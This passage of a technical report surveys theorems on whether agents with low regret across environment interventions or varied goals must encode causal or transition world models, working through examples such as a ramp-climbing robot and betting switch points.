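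But a function can ignore its input. Suppose full power brings the room to 35 degrees by evening whatever the weather. A controller that always chooses full power makes every evening the same, so no regulator could do better by this standard. Its constant policy carries no information about the room, yet the policy counts as a model of the room. The output doesn't have to be useful either. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a home to 350°F.

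Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that this definition of a model also covers systems that don't use one, so the theorem isn't evidence that agents need internal models. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

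### Selection theorems and a repair

The good regulator theorem was an early attempt at a selection theorem. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* describes the aim of this research programme as proving that agents selected by some criterion have some property, such as a world model or a modular structure. Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that older results in control theory show how an agent could act optimally by keeping track of its beliefs, but don't prove that it has to.

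johnswentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, repaired the theorem in several steps. The regulator may have imperfect knowledge of the system, and it maximises expected utility instead of predictability. It also has to store what it has observed before it finds out which goal it will pursue.

For example, suppose a regulator reads a weather forecast in the morning and can keep only a note of it. In the afternoon, someone offers it a bet on rain. If the bet is always at even odds, the note only has to record whether rain is more likely than not. If the bet could be at any odds, the note has to record the probability itself, because at some odds a 60% chance of rain and a 70% chance call for different choices. In general, if the possible goals are varied enough and the memory holds nothing unnecessary, the memory must contain the same information as the probabilities of the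 system's states, given what the regulator observed, so a constant memory is no longer enough.

Knowing these probabilities does not require any causal knowledge. The controller could know the chance of rain without knowing what would happen if someone seeded the clouds. Richens and Everitt reach a conclusion about causes by keeping the goal fixed and changing the environment.

### The decision task and the changes to it

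In the task, an agent observes some variables and makes one decision. Its utility depends on the decision and the environment. For example, a doctor sees a patient's symptoms and decides whether to give pain relief, and the benefit depends on which diseases the patient has. The observer knows the utility function and which variables exist, but not how the variables affect each other or how likely their values are.

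The observer can change any environment variable by a rule that doesn't refer to the other variables, such as fixing its value, adding a constant or swapping 0 and 1. Richens and Everitt call these local interventions. This definition excludes rules such as "make the disease depend on the symptom", which would create a loop if the disease causes the symptom. Avoiding such loops would require already knowing the causal graph. The observer can also mix interventions, for instance performing one with probability 0.3 and another with 0.7, and can hide some of the agent's observations.

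The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no practice in the new environment. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. An agent that had to work out the change for itself would face a harder task, so it would need at least the same knowledge.

After each change, the agent's regret must be no more than some amount δ. A single change that the agent handles badly is enough to break this regret bound. The theorems also need four conditions:

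- The decision doesn't affect any environment variable that affects the utility. Betting on a coin meets this condition, but heating a room to make it comfortable doesn't.
- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment variables. This excludes tasks where a constant policy would always do well.
- The variables include all their common causes, although the agent doesn't have to observe them.
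- The environment isn't finely tuned to hide a cause. Suppose X affects how widely Y varies but not its average, and expected utility depends only on the average. Changing X would then never change the best decision, so no policy could reveal its effect on Y. If someone chose an environment's probabilities and utilities at random, the chance of such a coincidence would be zero.

### The theorems and their converse

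If the agent's policy is optimal after every change, the policies together determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility (Theorem 1). If the agent has some regret, an observer can still recover an approximate model. As long as the regret is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the graph leaves out only weak causal links (Theorem 2).

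Conversely, someone with the causal model can calculate the best policy after any intervention, and a slightly inaccurate model leads to proportionally small regret (Theorem 3). *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) extends this direction to a planner that doesn't know what has changed. The planner assigns probabilities to the possible changes as well as to the state of the world, and its calculations keep the mathematical form that standard planning methods rely on.

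Theorem 3 applies to any utility function over the same variables. A causal model that an agent learned for one goal would therefore also work for any other goal in that environment. Richens and Everitt suggest this could explain how narrow training leads to general competence. Training still has to provide enough information. If an agent sees only how often a disease and a symptom occur together, it can't tell which causes the other. Without further assumptions, no training method can then prepare the agent for changes where the direction of causation matters.

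### Reading a probability from a switch

Suppose X is 1 with probability p, which the observer doesn't know. The agent can take either a guaranteed payment of 0.5 or a bet that pays 1 if X is 1 and nothing otherwise. If the agent chooses optimally and takes the bet, p must be at least 0.5.

To find the exact value, the observer makes the bet gradually worse. With probability r, the observer sets X to 0, and otherwise leaves it alone. The agent knows r but not whether the intervention has happened on a particular occasion. The bet now wins with probability (1 − r)p. As r increases, the bet eventually becomes worse than the certain payment, and an optimal agent switches. If it switches at r = 0.375, the two options are equally good there:

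(1 − 0.375) × p = 0.5, so p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

If the agent had taken the certain payment from the start, the observer would have mixed in an intervention that sets X to 1 until the agent started betting. The second condition guarantees that some intervention will change the best decision. As with Ann's bets and lottery tickets, the observer infers a probability from a point of indifference. Ann's indifference gave only her own estimate, but the agent's low regret guarantees that the probability is correct.

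### From probabilities to the graph

Now suppose the environment has a second variable, Y, that doesn't appear in the bet. Y is 1 in 60% of cases. X is 1 in 80% of cases when Y is 1 and in 30% when Y is 0, which makes 60% overall. These figures don't show whether Y affects X or X affects Y. The observer can find out by setting Y to each value and looking for the agent's switching point:

| Change to Y | Agent switches, if Y affects X | Agent switches, if X affects Y |
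|---|---|---|
| None | When the chance of setting X to 0 reaches 0.167 | When the chance of setting X to 0 reaches 0.167 |
| Set to 1 | When the chance of setting X to 0 reaches 0.375 | When the chance of setting X to 0 reaches 0.167 |
| Set to 0 | When the chance of setting X to 1 reaches 0.286 | When the chance of setting X to 0 reaches 0.167 |

If the switching point moves, Y affects X, and the observer can calculate that X is 1 with probability 0.8 when Y is set to 1 and 0.3 when Y is set to 0. If the point stays the same, Y has no effect on X and therefore none on the utility, so the recovered model leaves Y out.

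The observer can also work out s, the probability that Y is 1, even though no bet paid out on Y. With no change to Y, the switch at 0.167 shows that X is 1 with probability 0.6. Therefore 0.8s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.6, so s = 0.6. The observer can test for causes of Y in the same way, then for the causes of those causes, and so on back through the graph. With more variables, the observer separates direct causes from indirect ones by fixing all the variables off the path under study. A similar procedure covers variables that matter only because they affect what the agent observes, such as a harmless symptom that indicates a disease.

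Richens and Everitt find it surprising how much can be learned from one agent's decisions. The agent's only goal is utility, yet its policies reveal causal relations among variables that neither the agent nor the observer ever sees.

### What regret does to the estimate

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. Suppose p is 0.8 and the agent may lose up to 0.05. It can then switch anywhere between r = 0.3125 and r = 0.4375, because the two options differ by no more than 0.05 in that range, so the observer's estimate of p could be anything from 0.73 to 0.89. If the agent may lose only 0.01, the estimate will be between 0.78 and 0.82.

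This margin of error hides weak causal links. If setting Y changed the probability of X only from 0.80 to 0.78, an agent with a regret of 0.05 could switch decisions at the same point in both cases. Richens and Everitt's procedure therefore calculates a range for each probability and draws an arrow only when two ranges don't overlap, so it may miss weak links but never adds a false one.

A test of the method used 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, one of which affected the other, and a decision with two options. The simulated agent chose the better option unless both met the regret bound, in which case it chose at random. An algorithm that knew the utility function tried random mixing probabilities and used the agent's choices to estimate the mixing probability at which the agent switched options. When the agent could lose up to 30% of the difference in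 expected utility between the options, the algorithm identified the correct graph in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors seemed to grow less than proportionally with regret.

The simulated agent's choices came from a calculation based on the true environment. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a graph from imperfect choices, but doesn't test whether trained systems meet a regret bound.

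### What the agent has learned

Richens and Everitt conclude that the agent must have learned a causal model. In this report's terms, the model is recoverable but need not be internal, because a controller that looked up its switching points in a list could also meet the regret bound.

Evidence of an internal model must come from elsewhere. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment by Li and colleagues on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the experimenters altered its internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside its training data.

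The proofs also don't depend on where the policies come from. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor adapts to each new group of patients by trial and error. An observer could compute a causal model from the doctor's policies for all the groups, even if the doctor knew nothing about causes beforehand and learned each policy from new data. To conclude that the agent already had the causal information, we would also need the agent to respond well without retraining. A frozen policy meets this requirement if it takes a description of the change as input and still has low regret.

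### Decisions that affect the environment

The condition that the decision doesn't affect the environment excludes most agents, including robots, thermostats and most reinforcement learning systems. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that the result holds without this condition. A workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, describes the method in detail.

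In their example, an AI system controls a lawn sprinkler and knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. The system gains utility from wet grass and loses some for using water. The observer looks for switching points as before, but in the workshop version they must already know which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and the probabilities that govern them. For the lawn, this means knowing how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass. The observer can then infer from the system's choices how likely rain is in each month.

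An observer therefore cannot use the extension to learn what a heater does to a room, because the method needs that information as an input. It can recover what happens further from the decision and how the rest of the environment works. It also assumes optimal policies, although Ceriscioli and Mohan were working on a version for agents with some regret.

If several agents share an environment, one robust agent can be enough for an observer to recover the whole causal model. The observer treats the other agents' decisions as ordinary variables that follow fixed policies. The observer can then use the model to calculate the best policy for every other agent.

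For tasks with many steps, the observer applies the method to two consecutive steps and treats the earlier decision as an ordinary variable. If the environment always works the same way, the result holds for every pair of steps. Otherwise, it may not hold for other steps. For example, if the observer studies a farm on two consecutive days in the rainy season, irrigation will seem to have no effect on the soil because it is already soaked. The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

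### When nobody tells the agent what has changed

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to work out from experience which environment they are in. In the earlier example of a controller wired to either a heater or an air conditioner, the right choice on a 14-degree morning depends on which device is connected. The morning temperature doesn't show which one it is, so a controller that does well in both cases must remember something from earlier that identifies the device.

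Yamin and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the controller's memory must differ between the two devices. Suppose the wrong setting lowers utility by at least 10 units, and the controller loses at most 1 unit on average with either device. If we ignore discounting of later rewards and assume that a 14-degree morning always comes, the controller can choose wrongly at most 10% of the time with each device. Its choice depends only on its memory and its goal, so someone who could read the memory could identify the connected device at least 90% of the time, if both were equally likely beforehand.

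Unlike Richens and Everitt's theorems, this result concerns the agent's internal state. But a single stored bit could distinguish the heater from the air conditioner without being a model of either. In a second theorem, Yamin and colleagues show that if the agent's memory is rich enough to predict the value of actions for a varied set of test goals, an observer can decode from it approximately what each action does. Assuming such a rich memory is a strong assumption, because the test goals are chosen so that their values are predictions about the next state. Low regret on the agent's ordinary goals doesn't guarantee that its memory is this rich.

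### Is the argument circular?

Critics can object that an agent could hardly succeed after every intervention without causal knowledge, so the premise already contains the conclusion. Richens and colleagues come close to making this objection in their later paper on goals, where they write that assuming low regret under interventions is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model to begin with".

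Theorems 2 and 3 of Richens and Everitt together show that low-regret policies for all the changes carry the same information as an approximate causal model, so anyone who grants that an agent has such policies must also grant that it has such a model. The premises of any valid proof imply its conclusion, so this alone is not a flaw. The argument would be circular in a harmful way only if nobody could establish that an agent had low regret without first assuming that it had causal knowledge.

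An evaluator can measure regret without that assumption. In the betting example, the evaluator sets r to 0.35, tries each option 1,000 times, records the average payouts and then checks which option the agent picks. The method works whether the agent reasons about causes, follows a list or uses a shortcut nobody has thought of.

Richens and Everitt designed their theorems to allow for such shortcuts. Earlier work on transportability, the study of when causal findings carry over to a new setting, considers only background knowledge that a causal graph can express. Restricting agents to that kind of knowledge, they write, would have made their result "proof by assumption". Deep learning systems can exploit many other regularities, which may be enough to handle a limited range of changes. The theorems show that no method can succeed across all local interventions unless its policies also encode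 the causal model.

The objection is stronger against claims about real systems, because there are infinitely many mixtures of interventions and an evaluator can test only some of them. An agent that has passed 1,000 tests could fail the next one. If the evaluator expects the agent to pass because it seems to understand the environment, the argument does become circular.

A few tests can still narrow the range of p. Suppose the agent bets when r is 0.35 and takes the certain payment when r is 0.40, and the evaluator's trials confirm that both choices were best. The first choice implies that p is at least 0.77, and the second implies that it is at most 0.83. These bounds require no assumption about how the agent would behave at any other value of r. An agent that chose at random would get both right a quarter of the time, so the evaluator needs to repeat the test and try other values near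 the switching point.

The agent's choices are evidence that its policy reflects p, a probability the evaluator has already learned from their own trials. Testing the agent is therefore not a quicker way to learn about the environment. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with a smaller set of changes to reveal part of the causal model, though they don't prove how much.

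## How low regret across many goals yields a model of transitions

Few evaluators can change how an AI system's environment works, but many systems accept a new goal with every request. Richens and colleagues therefore keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They prove that if an agent achieves enough goals nearly as often as any agent could, an observer can work out from its choices roughly how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

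Richens and colleagues' procedure infers a world model from a policy and a set of known goals. It complements two older procedures. Planning produces a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model.

### The environment, the goals and the failure rate

Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with a slippery ramp. When it drives forward from the foot of the ramp, it reaches the top with probability 0.7 and otherwise slides back down. A world model for this building is a table that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The observer knows the possible states and actions but not the probabilities.

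The theorem applies only to fairly simple environments. The building has a finite number of states, and the robot has at least two actions and always knows which state it is in. The probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and action, and it doesn't change over time. The robot can also get from any state to any other, even if that takes many attempts.

The simplest goals, such as "eventually be in the kitchen", concern what happens now, at the next step or eventually. An observer can chain them, as in "eventually be in the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher at the next step", or offer alternatives, as in "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

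The robot's policy takes a goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns one action. Its failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction by which its chance of success may fall below the best possible chance on any goal up to a given depth. If the best policy could get a machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume that the robot never chooses at random, but they assume nothing about its design, its training or the consistency of its preferences.

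### Finding a probability with an either-or goal

To find the probability of getting up the ramp, the observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Turn left, then try the ramp 10 times and reach the top at most k times.
- Turn right, then try the ramp 10 times and reach the top more than k times.

The first turn only shows which alternative the robot has chosen. After that, the robot can't do much to affect the result, because it can always get back to the foot of the ramp and each try succeeds with probability 0.7 whichever alternative it chose. Its best strategy is to choose the more likely alternative at the start.

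| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

As the observer raises k, an optimal robot switches from right to left between k = 6 and k = 7. The observer divides the midpoint, 6.5, by the ten tries to get an estimate of 0.65. Any true probability from about 0.645 to 0.741 would produce the same switch, so the observer can't narrow it down further with ten tries.

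The observer needs only the robot's first turn under each goal, so the robot never has to drive up the ramp during this procedure. It must choose before it can learn anything from trying. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have faced similar pressure where a failed attempt could kill them. A robot that could practise on the ramp first would not need to know the probability in advance.

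The observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. With 20 states and 5 actions, this means estimating 2,000 probabilities. For each one, the observer can find the switch by halving the range of k each time, which takes about eight goals for 250 tries, instead of testing every k.

A robot that sometimes fails may pick the less likely alternative when the two are almost equally likely. In the table, a failure rate of 0.1 is too low for this to happen. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot could switch one step early or late, so the estimate could also be 0.55 or 0.75.

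### How the error depends on depth

Theorem 1 limits the error for a true probability p, a maximum goal depth n and a failure rate δ:

error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each try adds two sub-goals, one for driving at the ramp and one for the result, and the first turn adds one more. So ten tries need a depth of 21, and 25 tries need a depth of 51. The formula applies to a slightly simpler estimate, which divides the first k at which the robot turns left by the number of tries.

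The proof starts from the switching point. If a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 switches at 7, then "7 or fewer" and "7 or more" successes must each have a probability of at least 0.47, because otherwise one of its choices would have fallen too far short of the better option. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity lands far from its average, so 7 can't be far from the expected number of successes.

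| True probability | Failure rate | Goal depth | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 4,501 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.02 |

The third row is surprising because this robot may achieve its goal only a tenth as often as the best policy. But the number of successes in 2,250 tries is almost always close to 1,575, so a robot that bet on a very different number would lose too often to meet even this lenient standard. Richens and colleagues conclude that long goals require an accurate model even from agents that often fail.

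The last row shows that the recovered model can omit rare accidents, including ones that matter a great deal to the robot's owner. Suppose the robot falls off the ramp on 1% of its tries. The possible error of 0.02 is larger than that probability, because 25 tries will usually include no falls. A robot that considered falls impossible would make exactly the same choices as one that knew the true rate. To guarantee an estimate within 0.001, the observer would need goals with a depth of about 22,000.

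In "model-free" training, developers train a policy directly without building a predictive model. Richens and colleagues argue that even an agent trained this way must learn a model if it is to achieve long and varied goals. If they are right, training such an agent is at least as hard as learning how its environment works. This is their reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representations because the world is its own best model. But Brooks could accept the theorem and still deny that the agent has an explicit representation, because the theorem guarantees only that a model can be recovered from the agent.

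### Why immediate goals need no model

A robot whose goals all concern the next step can pursue them optimally without revealing any transition probabilities. Suppose it is at the foot of the ramp and its goal is to be at the top one step later. Driving forward is the only action that could get it there, so it would drive forward even if that worked only 10% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that the choices of an optimal agent of this kind do not constrain any single transition probability. They consider environments in which every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal. The agent's choices are therefore consistent with every possible value of the probability.

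These choices still show that driving forward is at least as likely to reach the top as waiting, but not how likely either is. The either-or goal reveals more because it compares an action's chance of success with its chance of failure. Even with a single try at the ramp, the robot's first turn would show whether the probability of success is above one half.

### Recovering a model from trained agents

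Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. Their agents explored at random for 500 to 10,000 steps, built a model from what they saw, and used it to plan. The procedure had access only to the agents' choices. The table gives the error in the recovered probabilities, averaged over ten agents for each amount of experience.

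| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely on some goals, so Theorem 1 gave no guarantee for them. The procedure still worked fairly well because the agents' average regret was low. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals with an average regret of 4%, the error fell at about the rate the theorem predicts for agents that meet its assumption.

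Beyond a depth of 50, more experience helped much more than deeper goals. In 10,000 steps, an agent sees each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. An estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own models rather than the recovery procedure.

The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that plans with one. Because Richens and colleagues built these agents around explicit models, the experiment doesn't show whether model-free training would produce agents with the same information in their policies.

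### Average regret and random choices

Theorem 1 requires a limit on failure for every goal, which no evaluator could confirm by testing. Nayebi assumes only that the agent's regret is low on average over the either-or goals, and allows the agent to choose at random. An evaluator can estimate this average by testing a sample of goals.

The argument starts with a single bet. Suppose one option succeeds with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. An agent that sometimes picks the worse option loses 0.4 of success probability each time, which is 57% of the best possible 0.7. Its proportional regret is therefore:

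regret = chance of a wrong choice × (0.7 − 0.3) / 0.7

If the regret is at most 0.05, the agent can choose wrongly at most 8.75% of the time. If the two options had success chances of 0.52 and 0.48, it could choose wrongly up to 65% of the time at the same regret. So low regret reveals what an agent prefers only when one option is clearly better.

An agent that chooses with some randomness has no single switching point, so Nayebi adds up its probabilities of choosing "more than k" for every k. An optimal robot chooses it with certainty for k from 0 to 6 and never for larger k, so its total is 7. The observer subtracts one half and divides by 10 to get 0.65, as before. If a less reliable robot picks the better alternative only 90% of the time, its mistakes on either side of the switch partly cancel out, giving a total of 7 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 6.7 and an estimate of 0.62.

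Nayebi's limit on the average error has two main parts. The first shrinks as the number of tries grows, as in Theorem 1, but the second depends on the average regret and doesn't shrink. If the average regret is 0.05, the guarantee can't bring the average error much below 0.05, however deep the goals are. The weaker assumption allows an agent to be completely wrong about a few transitions if it does well on the rest, and deeper goals don't force it to correct them.

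*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows random choices but keeps the limit on failure for every goal. The failure rate must then be below one half, because a robot that flips a coin for its first turn and does everything else perfectly will succeed at least half as often as the best policy, yet we can learn nothing about the ramp from its first turn.

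The guarantee is also looser than the one for agents that never choose at random. For a probability of 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error could be up to 0.18 at depth 51 and 0.04 at depth 501, compared with 0.10 and 0.03 in Theorem 1. Cifuentes finds this unsurprising, because randomised methods often require less understanding of a problem, as with a well-known randomised test for prime numbers that relies on simpler mathematics than the corresponding deterministic test.

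### Counterfactuals and simultaneous causes

Nayebi points out that the recovered probabilities describe the effects of interventions, provided that the agent's choice of action works like setting a variable from outside. For example, they give the probability that the robot reaches the top if something makes it drive forward. They generally don't determine counterfactuals, such as what would have happened on the same occasion if the robot had done something else.

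Suppose the robot has a slow gear and a fast gear, and each gets it up the ramp half the time. In one building, gusts of wind determine whether each try succeeds, so either both gears would work or neither would. In another building, exactly one of the two gears would work on each try. If the robot fails in the slow gear, the fast gear would also have failed in the first building but would have succeeded in the second. The two buildings have the same transition probabilities, so every goal is equally achievable in both, and an optimal robot could follow the same policy in each. If each action had only one possible result in a given state, the transition table would also determine what would have happened in the other gear.

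The transition table also doesn't show how parts of a state affect each other at the same moment. Suppose each state records whether the ramp is wet and whether a lamp beside it is lit, and the two usually go together. Water might trigger the lamp, or the lamp's heat might melt frost and wet the ramp. The probability of each combination after each action can be the same in both cases, so the robot can plan for any goal without knowing which is true.

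The difference would matter if someone unplugged the lamp. Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to agents that must handle this kind of change. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same environment.

### Simpler goals and narrower competence

The either-or goals are strange tasks to give an agent. For ten tries at the ramp, the formal goal lists all 1,024 possible orders of successes and failures. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that this class of goals feels unnatural, and that succeeding at it is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues note that their proof needs only a small number of these goals, and they expect that other sets of simple tasks would also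 be enough.

Cifuentes shows that goals with just two possible sequences can replace the long lists. The observer asks the robot to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. Three successes in a row have a probability of 0.7³, or 0.34, and four have a probability of 0.24. A single failure has a probability of 0.30, so an optimal robot prefers three successes to one failure, but prefers one failure to four successes. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the probability of success is between 0.68 and 0.72.

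Longer runs give a more precise estimate. The robot would choose 33 successes in a row over 10 failures in a row, but 10 failures over 34 successes, which puts the probability of success between 0.697 and 0.701. Cifuentes proves that the error now shrinks in inverse proportion to the depth of the goals, apart from a logarithmic factor, rather than to the square root of the depth. Richens and colleagues used similar goals in their experiment, but without such a strong guarantee.

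The disadvantage is that even the best robot almost never achieves these goals. A run of 33 successes has a probability of about 8 in a million, so an evaluator would need millions of trials to measure the robot's failure rate on such goals. By contrast, the best policy achieves the original either-or goals at least half the time.

Another objection is that no real agent is competent at everything its body could do. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) consider agents that are competent only with certain actions in certain states, which they call affordances. For example, a robot hand can pick up a block beside it, but not one across the room. They prove that if an agent plans well with its affordances, its policy encodes a partial world model that covers only those affordances.

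The theorem also allows the agent to fail badly on some tasks. Suppose its chance of success falls more than 0.1 short of the best possible on at most 10% of tasks of depth 51. Then the chance that a recovered probability is off by more than about 0.18 is at most 18%. With tasks of depth 501, an error above 0.13 is almost impossible.

These figures rest on the assumption that failing one task doesn't make failing others more likely. That is implausible for the either-or goals, since a robot with a mistaken belief about the ramp would probably fail many goals that involve it. Testing it on more of those goals would then repeat the mistake instead of averaging it out.

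Khetarpal and colleagues also ran experiments in which a language model predicted the results of actions in a simulated block-moving task. With three blocks, a search over all actions found no reward within its budget of four simulations. When the search considered only actions that a language model had selected as affordances, it succeeded in 2.75 simulations on average. This supports the idea that partial models are useful for planning, but it doesn't test the theorem, because the experimenters got the predictions by prompting the language model rather than recovering them from a policy.

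### How much one reward reveals

Harwood and colleagues ask how much an observer learns about the environment from knowing a policy that is optimal for a single reward, without using any special goals.

Suppose a room can be cold or warm, and a controller can switch a device on or off in either state, so there are four possible policies. An observer knows that the controller gets more reward when the room is warm, but doesn't know what the device does. If the observer then learns that the best policy is "on when cold, off when warm", they can rule out every environment where another policy would be better.

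The proof shows that learning which of the four policies is best rules out exactly three quarters of the possible environments. If "on when cold, off when warm" is best in an environment, swapping the effects of "on" and "off" in the cold room makes "off when cold, off when warm" best. This swap pairs every environment where the first policy is best with one where the second is best, so the two policies are best in equal shares of the possible environments. The same argument works for any two policies. Each of the four is therefore best in a quarter of the environments, and learning which one is best provides 2 bits of information.

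With n states and m actions, an optimal policy provides n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. This holds for any reward that varies between states, whether the agent maximises total reward over a fixed period, discounted reward or long-run average reward. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides about 46 bits. A full description of that environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities, so an optimal policy for one reward leaves almost everything about those probabilities unknown.

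The agent doesn't necessarily store this information. Under Harwood and colleagues' assumptions, the policy "always switch on" provides as many bits as any other, although a device with no sensors could follow it. The observer learns from knowing that the policy is optimal, much as someone could learn about the climate from hearing that a house never needs a heater. The calculation also assumes that the observer starts with no reason to expect one action to work differently from another. Someone who already believed that heaters warm rooms would learn less on average. Harwood and colleagues make no claims about what form an internal model must take.

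### What an agent has to remember

The original theorem also assumes that the agent can see which state it is in. Cifuentes proves that the result for random choices still holds when the agent can't, even if every state looks the same. A robot that can't tell whether it is on the ramp can still do well because the either-or goals have no time limit. If it moves at random, it will eventually make all its tries, and its chance of success will be as high as under any other policy. It needs knowledge only for the first turn, when it has to choose the more likely alternative.

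Such a robot could achieve a goal without noticing, because the goal concerns states it can't see. Cifuentes points out that a robot whose goals concerned only its observations wouldn't need to know the hidden transitions. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, since moving at random would no longer be optimal.

Nayebi instead asks agents to predict what they will observe. Each test has a series of actions and a possible result, such as "drive forward twice and see the sign on the upper floor". The agent bets for or against the result, and then the actions follow automatically. As with the earlier bets, an agent with low average regret can't often bet wrongly when one side is clearly more likely.

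Even an optimal agent's bets reveal only whether each result is more likely than not. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities but the same best bet on every test. To recover the probabilities, the observer can offer the agent a choice between betting on each test and a range of lotteries, as with Ann's bets on rain. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.15 if the average regret is 0.01, and at most 0.05 if there is no regret. Under further assumptions about how predictions change after each step, the observer can also recover the rules for updating them.

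These bets also limit what an agent can forget while keeping its regret low, much as the heater and the air conditioner did in Yamin and colleagues' first theorem. Suppose the robot reaches the foot of the ramp in the dark. It has a 0.7 chance of getting up if the ramp is dry and 0.3 if it is wet, and its only clue is whether it heard rain earlier. If its memory is the same whether or not it heard rain, its average regret over the two cases is at least 0.29, even if it chooses its bets at random.

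Nayebi shows that if the environment switches between conditions that call for opposite bets, a competent agent must keep track of the current condition. Nayebi compares such lasting internal variables to emotions, but only in their function. If tasks fall into separate groups, memory must preserve the distinctions required for each group. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, although a single undivided memory could meet the requirement. Two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tests, and remember nothing the tests don't require, must also draw the same distinctions, so an observer could translate the memory states of one into those of the other.

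Yamin and colleagues tested their theorems about memory in a small simulated maze. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach either the upper or the lower end. In one version, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and nothing tells the agent which version it is in. After training the agents, Yamin and colleagues used a simple classifier to read the version from each agent's internal state at the fork. They also trained a decoder to predict the next state from the internal state and the chosen action.

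| Agent | Success rate | Version read correctly on later visits to the fork | Decoder's errors at the fork | Errors when ignoring the internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Sees the last three steps | 88% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent network, sees states | 75% | 97% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent network, sees states and actions | 78% | 100% | 28% | 48% |

On an agent's first visit to the fork, the classifier did no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor reveals which version the agent is in. After an agent with memory had tried one arm and come back, the classifier could identify the version almost perfectly from the agent's internal state. The agent without memory did worse than the 50% it could have achieved by always committing to an arm. It often hesitated at the fork until time ran out.

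The most successful agent with memory was not the one whose internal state best predicted the next state. This fits Yamin and colleagues' two theorems, since telling the versions apart can take less information than predicting the result of every action. Differences in training probably also matter, because even a recurrent agent told which version it was in succeeded only 78% of the time.

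## Causal tests, rationality axioms and regret bounds compared

The regret theorems let an observer who already knows an agent's goal infer facts about the environment from the agent's choices. In the causal test, the experimenter controls the environment and finds out what the agent is trying to achieve. An observer who uses the rationality axioms doesn't need to know the goal or the environment, but the beliefs inferred from the agent's choices may be false.

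| | Causal test | Rationality axioms | Regret bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer knows beforehand | Which variables exist, and how to set them and their mechanisms | Which options the agent could choose | The agent's goal, and which states or variables exist |
| What the observer records | Whether behaviour changes once the agent has learned about a change | How the agent ranks every option | What the agent chooses under many changes or goals |
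| What the observer assumes about the agent | It responds to every change in the best way | Its preferences are consistent | It does nearly as well as possible in the real environment |
| Does the result include goals? | Yes | Yes, as utilities that fit the ranking | No, the observer supplies them |
| Does it include the agent's own beliefs? | No | Yes, if the agent has the beliefs that fit its ranking | No |
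| Does it include the true environment? | Yes, but the experimenter learns about it directly | No | Yes, from the agent's choices |

The causal test's graph shows both how the environment works and what the agent wants. But in the mouse example, the experimenter learns how the environment works by changing the ice and moving the cheese, and could learn the same things with a clockwork mouse.

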